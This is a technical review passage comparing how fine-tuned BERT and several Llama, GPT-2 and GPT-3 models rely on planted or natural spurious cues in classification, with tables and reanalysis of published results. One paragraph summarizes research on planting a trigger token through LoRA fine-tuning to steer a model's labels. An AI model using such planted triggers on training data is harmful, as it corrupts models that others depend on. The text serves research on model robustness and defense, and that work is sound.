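Llama3-8b's register gap has a different problem, which affects many of the Yelp scores. Yelp's test sets contain equal numbers of each rating, so macro F1 should be close to accuracy, as it is for BERT (0.625 and 63.4% with "honestly"). In the same setting, Llama2-7b has an accuracy of 71.9% but a macro F1 of only 0.514. At that accuracy, its macro F1 could not be below about 0.6 if it had always answered with one of the five ratings. Answers outside those ratings are a likely explanation. The Llamas write their rating as text, and standard scoring software treats any other number, such as 0 or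 6, as an extra label with an F1 of zero. Two extra labels would lower a macro F1 of 0.719 to 0.514, even if each appeared only once in 10,000 reviews.

Accuracy does not have this problem. On the Yelp register cue, Llama3-8b's accuracy fell by 8.6 points, from 69.5% to 61.0%, and BERT's fell by 19.3. The macro F1 gap of 0.251 therefore greatly overstates the cue's effect on Llama3-8b. Across all twelve settings, the mean accuracy gap is 36 points for BERT and 18 for both Llama2-13b and Llama3-8b, so the Llama models' overall advantage holds for both scores.

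### Did the Llamas simply learn less?

In macro F1, the Llamas score below BERT in 30 of 36 comparisons on the ordinary test sets, but above it in 31 of 36 when the cue points the wrong way. Learning less therefore can't fully explain the Llamas' small gaps, because it should not make them better than BERT when the cue is misleading.

On Yelp the worry is mostly a product of the scoring problem.

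| "Honestly" in Yelp, accuracy (%) | Ordinary test | Unmodified reviews | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.4 | 54.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama2-7b | 71.9 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Llama3-8b | 72.6 | 70.0 | 67.0 |

The two Llamas are more accurate than BERT in every column. Learning the cue also reduced BERT's accuracy on unmodified reviews. It scored 61.0% on them with the weaker cue (λ = 0.6), 7 points more than with the strong one. Llama2-7b scored about 70% with either cue.

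The objection is stronger on Go Emotions. With "honestly" planted in the training comments, BERT scored 91.4% on the ordinary test set and 88.8% on unmodified comments. Llama2-13b had a smaller gap but was clearly worse at the task, scoring 76.1% and 75.7%. Its gap also varied widely between runs, averaging 21 points of accuracy with a standard deviation of about 25.

The Llamas probably also had an advantage that had little to do with resisting cues. A model with billions of parameters, pretrained on a large part of the web, may be able to rate a restaurant review before any fine-tuning. BERT had to learn the five-star scale from 9,500 examples, and "honestly" was much easier to learn than the fine differences between three and four stars. Zhou and colleagues did not test the Llamas before fine-tuning or vary the amount of training data, so their results cannot separate better prior knowledge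 of the task from a weaker tendency to learn cues.

### Where the Llamas rely on cues too

Style cues on Go Emotions misled every model. The Llama models had macro F1 gaps between 0.31 and 0.37. For author style, Llama3-8b's accuracy gap (57 points) was slightly larger than BERT's (55).

Part of this may come from the rewriting. After tuning on the author-style data, Llama3-8b scored 84.0% on the original comments but 74.8% on the rewritten ones, even though the style pointed to the right label. Turning a one-line comment into Shakespearean English apparently removes some of the emotion, which leaves a model with less information besides the style. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well the rewritten comments kept the attitude of the originals, and the averages were just above 4 out of 5, where 4 meant "75% similar". They acknowledge that rewriting could change the correct label of middling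 texts.

Llama3-8b's gap on concept correlation is harder to dismiss. In training, each palate review came with an aroma review of the same rating. When the aroma ratings no longer matched, Llama3-8b's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1%, and BERT's from 91.2% to 69.5%. Llama2-7b's fell by only 2.4 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's better pretraining may help it detect subtle features, which would also make it more susceptible to subtle cues. The category result does not fit that idea well, because using the category cue requires some knowledge of geography, and Llama3-8b hardly used it. The concept gap also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, and it disappeared when the cue was slightly weaker.

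### The effect of cue strength

Weakening the cue in the training data reduced reliance on it for nearly every model and cue, and most for BERT. These are the mean macro F1 gaps over the twelve settings, calculated from the appendix.

| λ in training | BERT | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.327 | 0.113 | 0.164 | 0.152 |
| 0.8 | 0.124 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.053 |

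At λ = 0.6, BERT's mean gap is almost the same as those of Llama2-13b and Llama3-8b. The accuracy gaps are also similar, at 5.9 points for BERT, 4.6 for Llama2-13b and 5.1 for Llama3-8b. For the register cue on Go Emotions, BERT has the smallest gap of the four models (0.116, against 0.128 to 0.165 for the Llamas). The evidence that Llamas are much more robust than BERT therefore comes mainly from the strongest cues.

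λ = 0.6 is still a fairly strong cue, since "honestly" appears in 60% of five-star reviews and in no one-star reviews. BERT's gap for that cue was nevertheless only 0.023, down from 0.310 at full strength. One difference is that at λ = 1 every five-star review in the training set contains the word. At λ = 0.8, about 380 of the 1,900 do not, and they show the model that a review can have five stars without it. That fits the account that Tu and colleagues gave of word overlap, in which pretrained models learn from the exceptions to a cue. It can't be the full explanation, because no one-star review contains "honestly" at any value of λ.

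Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the word "honestly" moved BERT's predictions. On 100 Yelp reviews, they used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score for a label among the words of the input. "Honestly" added an average of 1.58 to the five-star score at λ = 1 and 0.53 at λ = 0.8, while other words averaged close to zero. They did not run this analysis on the Llama models.

### How unequal the fine-tuning was

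All four models trained on the same data, but not in the same way.

| | BERT | Llamas |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | the model's own weights | small added matrices (QLoRA) |
| Output | a label from a classifier | a rating or label number written as text |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0005 (Yelp), 0.002 (others) |
| Epochs: Yelp / Go Emotions / Beer | 15 / 15 / 20 | 10 / 4 / 8 |
| Runs | 5 | no number given |

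QLoRA is a memory-saving form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps the pretrained weights fixed, in compressed form, and trains only small matrices added to them. *LoRA Users Beware* (Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues, 2025) suggests that keeping most of a model unchanged does not protect it from planted cues. In its experiments, language models were tuned with LoRA on data in which a single date token marked one of two classes. On the project page, a model tuned with a token for the first class put 24,686 of 25,000 texts in that class, compared with 14,003 for the base model, and one tuned with a token for the second class put 24,488 in the second. The conference version reports that the least resource-intensive LoRA configurations were the most vulnerable to aggressive planting.

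So LoRA alone probably does not explain the Llamas' smaller gaps. Zhou and colleagues did not tune BERT with LoRA or train all of a Llama's weights, so we don't know how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning on their cues.

The number of epochs could also matter. On Go Emotions, BERT went through the data nearly four times as often as the Llamas, which gave it more opportunity to fit both the task and the cue. But longer training has sometimes made models rely less on word overlap. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes another such case, in which BERT did better on HANS after more than ten epochs. It is therefore hard to predict which way unequal training might bias the comparison.

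BERT-base is also not very representative of encoders. RoBERTa relies less on word overlap than BERT does, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that it does not rely at all on the cues BERT used for "contradiction". Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on the same cues would have shown how much of the difference between BERT and the Llama models comes from BERT's older pretraining.

### Robust training as an alternative to size

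Zhou and colleagues tested three methods designed to reduce reliance on cues, all using models far smaller than the Llamas. A2R and CR (causal rationalization) select the part of a text that should justify the label, then predict the label from that part. AFR fine-tunes BERT and then retrains its last layer, giving more weight to examples from under-represented groups.

| Mean macro F1 over the 12 settings | Ordinary test | Cue reversed | Gap |
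|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| A2R | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| CR | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| AFR | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

A2R has only 2 million parameters, but its gap is close to Llama3-8b's and, as Zhou and colleagues point out, smaller in seven of the twelve settings. In six of those seven, however, A2R also scores lower than Llama3-8b with the cue reversed. Its gap is small because it does much worse when the cue helps, and it scores lower than ordinary BERT on the cue-reversed sets.

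A2R's one success was on the category cue, where its gaps were only 0.004 and 0.011. It selects whole sentences, so it can leave out "I wrote this review in Austria". A writing style runs through every sentence, so A2R cannot avoid it this way, and it did worse than BERT on Yelp's style cues.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with planted cues. It tested Invariant Risk Minimization, which looks for relationships between text and label that stay the same across several training environments. The method rejected the planted cues in every causal structure evaluated, even when the environments differed little. It needs several such environments, whereas the training sets of Zhou and colleagues each had a single cue strength.

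### Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B at extreme cue strengths

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two newer and smaller decoders, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Both had a classifier on top, as BERT does, so they chose between two labels and did not write out an answer. (The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but the Llama identifier it gives belongs to the base model.)

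Singh planted two of the cues in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For the capitalization cue, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lowercase. For the speaker cue, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Singh added the cue to a chosen share of the training sentences and left the rest clean. The gap here is accuracy on sentences that all have the helpful cue minus accuracy on clean sentences, not the usual comparison with a reversed cue.

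Llama scored 93.2% on clean text with no capitalization cue in training, but 49.0%, about the same as guessing, when 99% of the training sentences had the cue. Gemma fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The speaker prefix did less harm. When it was in 99% of the training sentences, the gap was about 30 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma, compared with 51 and 39 for capitalization.

However, the clean test still contains the capitalization cue. SST-2's sentences are all lowercase, so the capitalization rule predicts positive for every clean sentence and is wrong on all the negative ones. A score of 49% is what one would expect from a model that labels nearly everything positive. Clean sentences have no speaker prefix, so a model that learned the prefix rule has no misleading cue to follow. This difference could account for much of the contrast between the two cues.

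The decline was also uneven. Llama's gap for capitalization was 14.4 points with the cue in 90% of the sentences, 17.8 at 95% and 51 at 99%. These runs apparently used 2,000 training sentences, so the number of clean sentences fell from 100 at 95% to 20 at 99%. In a separate experiment with 10,000 sentences, a 99% cue left 100 clean sentences, and Llama scored 69.6% on clean text. The number of clean sentences may therefore matter as well as their share, although the larger training set also meant more training steps.

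Singh's third cue was natural word overlap in MNLI, with the labels reduced to entailment and non-entailment. As the share of training examples that fit the overlap rule rose from 0% to 99%, Llama's gap went from −17.1 to 14.7 points. Singh attributes the negative gap to an easier balanced test set. A simpler explanation is that the model could have learned the opposite rule, since every training example at 0% contradicted the overlap rule.

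### The angle between task and cue

The main aim of Singh's paper is to predict from a model's internal activations when a cue will do damage. At each layer, Singh trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the activations as input. One predicted the correct label and the other predicted which version of the cue was present. Each probe gives a direction in the space of activations, w_task or w_cue, along which the thing it predicts varies. The measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

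entanglement = |cos(w_task, w_cue)| = |w_task · w_cue| / (‖w_task‖ ‖w_cue‖)

A cosine of 0 means the cue and task directions are at right angles, so a change in the cue does not move the activations along the task direction. A cosine of 1 means the directions are on the same line. The measure rests on the idea that a model can represent a cue without using it. In the speaker experiments, the probe could read the prefix from the activations almost perfectly, but the cosine was low.

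In the 10,000-sentence runs, Llama's final cosine was 0.28 for capitalization and 0.007 for the speaker prefix. A cosine of 0.28 is an angle of about 74 degrees, which is close to a right angle. But 0.28 is well above chance, since two random directions in Llama's 2,048-dimensional activation space would have an absolute cosine of about 0.02.

The measure separates the most harmful cue from the other two but does not rank all three. During training with a 99% cue, Llama's cosine in the deeper layers was roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for the speaker prefix and 0.10 to 0.15 for word overlap, although the gaps were 30 points for the speaker prefix and 15 for word overlap. The different tasks and test sets also complicate any ranking.

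Singh then added a penalty that discourages overlap between the two directions. Accuracy on the clean or balanced test rose by exactly 10.0 points in both models for capitalization and word overlap, and fell by exactly 0.2 points in both for the speaker prefix. Such uniform changes across different models and tasks are unusual, and the result needs independent replication. The main experiments used a single random seed, and Singh labels the curves for three further seeds "illustrative". The results show that small modern decoders can fail badly, but not whether BERT would fail more, because Singh did not train BERT on these cues.

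### Comparisons with more closely matched training

Larger decoders can also learn a cue completely when the data contain no exceptions. Zhang and Pavlick put a BERT-style classifier on Llama2-7b and fine-tuned it on MNLI. As a check on their method, they trained it further on generated examples in which every entailed pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs with full overlap then dropped towards zero, the same failure seen in BERT-base, although Llama2-7b has over 60 times as many parameters.

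The closest thing to a matched comparison of encoders and decoders uses natural cues. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) fine-tuned several kinds of model as classifiers under the same experimental set-up, as baselines for a new training method. One of these, T5, is an encoder-decoder, which reads input with an encoder and produces output with a decoder.

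| Model | Type | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | encoder | 73.8 | 42.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 74.7 | 45.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | decoder | 61.2 | 44.9 |
| GPT-2 large | decoder | 70.8 | 47.5 |
| T5-large | encoder-decoder | 77.8 | 50.1 |
| T5-3B | encoder-decoder | 78.9 | 51.2 |

GPT-2 medium, which is about the same size as BERT-large, scored 12.6 points lower than it on HANS and 2 points higher on PAWS, so neither type of model was consistently better. GPT-2 large is roughly twice the size of BERT-large but still scored 3 points lower on HANS. Within each family the larger model did better, by 9.6 points on HANS for GPT-2 but by only 1.1 for T5. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show how much of each difference comes from the cue and how much from general ability. The pretraining text also differed between families.

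Researchers could avoid that last difference by fine-tuning the paired encoders and decoders introduced in *Seq vs Seq* (2025) on the same planted cues. The pairs range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Outside generative tasks, the encoders typically beat the next larger decoder. In one comparison, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. A fair test would also have to compare the models at similar accuracy on clean text.

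## BERT against GPT-2: whether predicting labels or modelling text matters

A fine-tuned BERT outputs a label directly. A decoder can do much the same, but it can also classify a text by finding which label makes that text most probable. A difference between BERT and a decoder could therefore come from how researchers obtain the label, regardless of model size. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, first with small synthetic networks and then with BERT and GPT-2.

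### Three ways to obtain a label

Let x be a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, and y a label. In label prediction, the usual method for BERT, the encoder turns the text into a vector h, and a small classifier with weights W gives each label a probability:

P(y | x) = softmax(Wh)

Training raises the probability of the correct label and has no other goal.

In label generation, the label follows the text, and a decoder learns to predict every token in the sequence:

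log P(x, y) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) + log P(y | x)

At test time, the model takes the text as input and outputs the most probable label as the next token, so its answer depends only on the last term.

In text scoring, the label comes first and the model learns to predict the text that follows it. To classify a text, the researchers run the model once for each possible label and keep the best:

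chosen label = the y with the highest log P(y) + Σₜ log P(xₜ | y, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

This is Bayes' rule, where log P(y) reflects how common each label is. Kasa and colleagues treat all labels as equally common, so that term drops out. They call label prediction "discriminative", text scoring "generative" and label generation "pseudo-generative".

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) had already used text scoring with prompted models in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*. Text scoring outperformed asking for the label directly, and they attributed this to its more stable results.

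### Two small networks on synthetic data

The controlled test uses synthetic data with two labels, +1 and −1. Each example has a core feature that depends on the label, a cue feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and some noise features. One network, a standard multilayer perceptron with 17,410 parameters, predicts the label. The other, called MADE, has 18,440 parameters and models the features one after another, given the label, which is the equivalent of text scoring. Both networks have the same width, depth, optimizer and stopping rule.

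The label-predicting network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than MADE with small, medium and large training sets. Adding noise features reduced MADE's accuracy to close to chance but barely affected the label-predicting network. A pair of small transformers showed the same pattern.

Kasa and colleagues explain this by what each model has to learn. A model that scores text must capture every regularity associated with the label, including the cue, so when the cue is reversed, it gives the text a low probability under the correct label. A model that predicts labels can ignore any feature it does not need for the prediction.

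The choice between predicting labels and modelling text can't be the whole explanation. By Bayes' rule, a perfect text-scoring model and a perfect label-predicting model would give identical probabilities. Both would use the cue, because it is informative in the training data, where it can shift the log-odds by up to log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2. The difference must come from the errors that imperfect models make.

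One likely source, which the paper does not discuss, is that MADE describes each feature with a single bell curve. Among examples labelled +1, the cue actually has two peaks, a large one at +μ and a small one at −μ. The best-fitting single curve has a mean of 0.8μ and, if the peaks are narrow, a variance of about 0.36μ². A cue value of μ then counts as

2 × 0.8μ × μ / 0.36μ² ≈ 4.4

in log-odds, twice what it is worth. So the experiment changes more than the training goal. It also compares a network that assumes the wrong shape for the data with one that makes no such assumption.

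### Film reviews in two styles

For the first language test, Kasa and colleagues added a style cue to SST-2. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite positive sentences mostly in Gen Z slang ("Ngl this movie's lowkey intense") and negative ones mostly in mock-Shakespearean English. The share of training sentences that followed this pairing ranged from 50%, where style does not help predict the label, to 90%.

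At 90%, worst-group accuracy was near zero for text-scoring GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT, though both had an overall accuracy of about 90%. BERT's 27% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so BERT also relied heavily on the style.

GPT-2's overall accuracy of about 90% does not fit the paper's description of the test, in which styles are assigned at random. With four groups of roughly equal size and accuracy near zero on one of them, overall accuracy could not be much above 75%. The 90% makes sense if the test sentences kept the 90/10 pairing. A model that used only style would then score 90% overall and 0% on its worst group, almost exactly GPT-2's result.

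GPT-2 also did worse than BERT at every cue strength, including at 50/50, where there is no cue to follow, so part of its deficit must have another cause, such as weaker ability at the task. The gap widened steadily as the cue became stronger, which is better evidence of reliance on the cue. However, each result comes from a single random seed.

Style may be an especially harmful cue in text scoring, which adds up evidence from every word. Style affects nearly every word of a sentence, while the sentiment may depend on one or two. An ideal model would infer the style from the first few words and give later signs of it little extra weight. A model that does this poorly counts the same cue many times.

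### Toxic comments

CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Its natural cue is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or race. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

Kasa and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained BERT (about 110 million parameters) and GPT-2 (about 137 million). Each cell gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

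| Model and method | 3.3M | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, label prediction | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, text scoring | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label generation | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Masked-word model, label as the hidden word | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

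Text scoring does worse than BERT at every size. Label generation recovers about two-thirds of the loss in the pretrained GPT-2, and it beats BERT by around 10 points at the two middle sizes. The two GPT-2 versions have the same architecture and differ mainly in where the label goes, so the method matters.

It is less clear that the identity cue is responsible. A simpler explanation for the smallest text-scoring model's 0.0 is that it answers "not toxic" every time. By Idrissi and colleagues' count, 88.7% of the training comments are non-toxic. A model that always gave that answer would get about 88.6% accuracy overall, 0% on every toxic group, and a weighted F1 of 0.833, exactly the figure that Kasa and colleagues report for this model. The smallest masked-word model has identical scores. Both models have a single layer, and an earlier paper from the same team, *Generative or Discriminative?*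 (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), found that among one-layer models only the label-predicting encoder kept improving with more data.

The larger models may also answer "toxic" too rarely. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that supplies this version of the dataset, reports that a standard encoder was only 57.4% accurate on toxic comments mentioning religions other than Christianity and Islam. About 15% of test comments mentioning those religions are toxic, a higher share than in the whole dataset, so following the identity cue should have helped the encoder flag them. Weighting toxic and non-toxic comments equally in training, without using identity information, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. A low score on this dataset can therefore mean that a model rarely answers "toxic", whether or not it relies on the identity cue.

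### The opposite finding, mainly from images

The title of Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, states their conclusion. Four of their five main benchmarks are image datasets, where the generative classifier is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It tries each label in turn and chooses the one that helps it remove the noise best. On Waterbirds, where the background is a cue for the type of bird, its worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for a standard label-predicting network. The generative model was much larger, but enlarging the standard network did not help.

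Their explanation, like that of Kasa and colleagues, starts from the fact that a generative model has to model the whole input. Li and colleagues see this as a protection. Once a label-predicting model can fit most training examples with the cue, its loss on them is close to zero and it learns little more from them. A generative model still has to model the rest of the input, so it goes on to learn the features that matter.

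Which effect is stronger depends on the data, as the paper's synthetic test shows. The test compares logistic regression, which predicts labels, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, LDA put almost no weight on the cue and did much better than logistic regression on the minority group. When the standard deviation was 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both overall and on that group.

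The bell-curve calculation above accounts for this reversal. LDA also fits one curve to a two-peaked cue that is right 90% of the time, so with plenty of data the cue again counts for about 4.4. A typical core value counts for 2/σ². When σ is 0.15 this is 89, and a reversed cue hardly matters. When σ is 0.6 it is only 5.6, and a reversed cue nearly cancels the core feature. Kasa and colleagues fairly criticize the comparison because LDA has an exact solution while logistic regression learns step by step. But the two sets of synthetic results are compatible, since text scoring resists a cue when the core feature is very reliable and can overuse the cue when it is not.

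The direct conflict is over CivilComments, the only text dataset in Li and colleagues' main tests. They trained small Llama-style decoders (15 and 42 million parameters) from scratch and compared methods within the same architecture.

| CivilComments, decoders trained from scratch | Overall (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, label prediction | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Li and colleagues, label generation | 91.7 | 35.4 |
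| Li and colleagues, text scoring | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Kasa and colleagues, label generation, 30.3M | 91.6 | 52.9 |
| Kasa and colleagues, text scoring, 30.3M | 89.7 | 27.1 |

The ranking of label generation and text scoring is reversed, by about 26 points each way. The reason may be that the text-scoring model of Li and colleagues labels too many comments toxic. It got 20.2% of comments wrong, but only about 11.4% of comments are toxic, so at least 8.8% of all comments must have been harmless ones that it labelled toxic. That is more than the label-predicting model's total error rate of 8.6%. A model that labels comments toxic so readily will do better on toxic groups whether or not it has learned to ignore identities.

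The rules for choosing the final model may have contributed. Li and colleagues chose models by accuracy averaged over the two labels, which rewards finding toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which mostly rewards getting the common label right. This cannot explain everything, because Li and colleagues applied their rule to all methods. A better test would adjust each model's threshold until all the models labelled the same share of comments as toxic. One baseline, an encoder trained with the two labels balanced, comes close to this. It scored 90.1% overall and 58.1% on the worst group. Text scoring did 3.3 points better than that encoder on the worst group and 10.3 points worse overall.

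Older work on question answering gives text scoring stronger support. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, trained models on about 1,000 questions whose answer was, for example, the only date in the passage. A model could learn to pick the date without reading the question, but the test passages contained several dates. A model that scored the question given each possible answer got 64.7% exactly right, against 35.4% and 40.0% for two label-predicting models. It was also trained, in a final stage, to prefer right answers to wrong ones, so it was not a pure case of text scoring. The cue in this test is also merely unhelpful, since every date fits it equally well, whereas in the reversed groups of SST-2 it counts against the right answer.

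### How Llama models produce labels

The largest models in these comparisons of BERT and GPT-2 have 137 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of Llama2-7b. Researchers also seldom classify texts with Llama by text scoring, which needs a separate run for every label. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared two more practical methods on Llama and similar models: adding a classifier to the last token's representation, and training the model to write the label. For the second, they computed the training loss on the label alone. That goal is closer to BERT's than the one in Kasa and colleagues' label generation, where the model also learns to predict the text. The Llama models that Zhou and colleagues tuned on planted cues also wrote their labels.

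The near-zero result for text-scoring GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to what a fine-tuned Llama will do. Label-generating GPT-2 is a closer match to Llama. With one run of each model, the pretrained version scored 4.2 points below BERT on the worst group of CivilComments. That gap is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 3.6 points that *WILDS* reports for repeated runs of a single encoder on the same dataset.

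## Prompted GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on BERT's known failures

During fine-tuning, BERT learned to treat word overlap as entailment. A prompted model doesn't go through this fine-tuning, so it might not follow that rule. In 2022, two teams tested much larger prompted models on HANS, and one team also used PAWS. Both models are now several generations old, but these were among the first tests of whether prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it keeps it from relying on a dataset's cues.

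### Why prompting might help, and why it might not

In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) present an argument for prompting that they credit to GPT-3's developers. Fine-tuning easily picks up spurious cues because large models can learn almost any regularity in their training data, and the labelled data for a single task are narrow. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and uses too few examples to show a pattern that runs through a whole dataset.

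A rough calculation supports the last point. By McCoy and colleagues' count, 2,419 of MNLI's 393,000 or so training pairs have a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise, which is about 0.6%. The chance that 16 random pairs include none of them is

(1 − 0.0062)¹⁶ ≈ 0.91

So most 16-example prompts contain no direct evidence for the overlap rule, though partial overlap is more common and could hint at a weaker version of it. Even fewer prompts, only about 1%, would contain evidence against the rule in the form of one of the 261 exceptions. A prompted model therefore has to rely on what it learned in pretraining, and if it already tends to predict "entailment" when two texts share their words, random MNLI examples will rarely correct it.

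### GPT-3 with 16 examples

In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) tested code-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 also known as Codex or GPT-3.5. They put 16 random training examples in the prompt, from MNLI for the HANS test and from QQP for the PAWS test. Their baselines were the scores that Tu and colleagues had obtained by fine-tuning BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on the full datasets.

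| Accuracy (%) | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Drop from MNLI to HANS | 14.8 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |
| Drop from QQP to PAWS | 51.2 | 49.5 | 9.8 |

Si and colleagues conclude that prompted GPT-3 is more robust than the fine-tuned models. The PAWS results support this much better than the HANS results do. On HANS, GPT-3 beats BERT-large by 3.9 points but scores 1.8 points below RoBERTa-large. Its accuracy drops less than RoBERTa-large's from MNLI to HANS only because it starts 11.5 points lower on MNLI. On PAWS, GPT-3's drop is about 40 points smaller than RoBERTa-large's, and 34 of those points come from higher accuracy on PAWS.

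*PAWS* (2019) reports that 31.3% of the pairs in the QQP version of its dataset are paraphrases. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would therefore score about 31%, not far below BERT-large, and one that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, only 5 points below GPT-3. Si and colleagues do not give separate scores for the two labels, so some of GPT-3's advantage over BERT-large could come from answering "not a paraphrase" more often.

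With four QQP examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did better on PAWS (80.5%) and worse on QQP (78.2%) than it did with 16. The PAWS score is far enough above 69% that the model must have distinguished many paraphrases from non-paraphrases. The decline on PAWS from four examples to 16 could mean that GPT-3 was picking up QQP's cue from the prompt, or just that the extra examples made it answer "paraphrase" more often.

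Two other versions of GPT-3 did much worse with 16 examples. Text-davinci-001, with 175 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on QQP and 42.4% on PAWS, barely above BERT-large's 40.1% on PAWS, so large size and prompting together were not enough to avoid the failure. (The paper's caption gives the datasets as MNLI and HANS, but the columns are QQP and PAWS.) Text-curie-001, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 40.1% on QQP and 32.1% on PAWS. Its drop of 8.0 points was smaller than code-davinci-002's, but its PAWS score was about what it would get by always answering "paraphrase".

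Si and colleagues also tested the models on contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to a text that change its correct label. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original texts to 84.2% on the edited ones, while GPT-3's went from 94.1% to 93.6%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, RoBERTa fell from 86.1% to 71.1% and GPT-3 from 85.5% to 80.0%. Here the models were about equally accurate on the original texts, so GPT-3's smaller drops reflect better performance on the edited ones. However, the edits do not target a single known cue.

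### The rules GPT-3 still followed

The breakdown of GPT-3's HANS score shows the cue gap directly, and the last two columns compare GPT-3's average for each rule with Tu and colleagues' figures for RoBERTa-base. The 2.3-point drop from MNLI to HANS is not a cue gap, because it compares two different datasets. A model that mistakes "neutral" for "contradiction" also loses accuracy on MNLI but not on HANS, where both count as non-entailment.

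| Rule | GPT-3, entailed | GPT-3, not entailed | Gap | GPT-3, average | RoBERTa-base, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 | −9.0 | 92.4 | 88.5 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 | 30.3 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| All | 86.4 | 64.3 | 22.1 | 75.3 | 74.1 |

GPT-3 was nearly always right when putting the same words in a different order changed the meaning. But on pairs that break the constituent rule, it wrongly answered "entailment" more than half the time. Across all of HANS, its gap is 22.1 points. Its averages are close to those of RoBERTa-base, which was trained on all of MNLI.

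This similarity complicates the explanation that models learn from exceptions in their fine-tuning data. Tu and colleagues found that 85% of the 727 exceptions in MNLI break only the lexical overlap rule, which they used to explain why RoBERTa improves most on that rule. GPT-3 also does best on that rule, though its prompt contained only 16 MNLI pairs. Exceptions in fine-tuning data therefore can't be the only reason, and the lexical overlap sentences may be easier for a well-pretrained model. Si and colleagues think GPT-3's remaining gaps most likely come from pretraining, but they did not test this.

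### Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS

Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG) is a 530-billion-parameter decoder from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Smith and colleagues turned each HANS pair into a true-or-false question and compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers. They took their prompt examples from HANS's training set, not from MNLI, so the prompts could include pairs that break the overlap rules. To make the test harder, they normally excluded examples built from the same template as the test pair.

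| HANS accuracy (%) | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| MT-NLG | 51.6 | 60.0 | 73.2 |

With no examples, MT-NLG did no better than chance, even though it was large and had not been fine-tuned. Smith and colleagues also tested copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. Most did best with two examples and worse with more. Only the copy with the most pretraining, on 270 billion tokens, benefited from longer prompts. GPT-2 stayed near chance at every prompt length. Smith and colleagues suggest that extra examples distract weaker models from the pair they have to judge.

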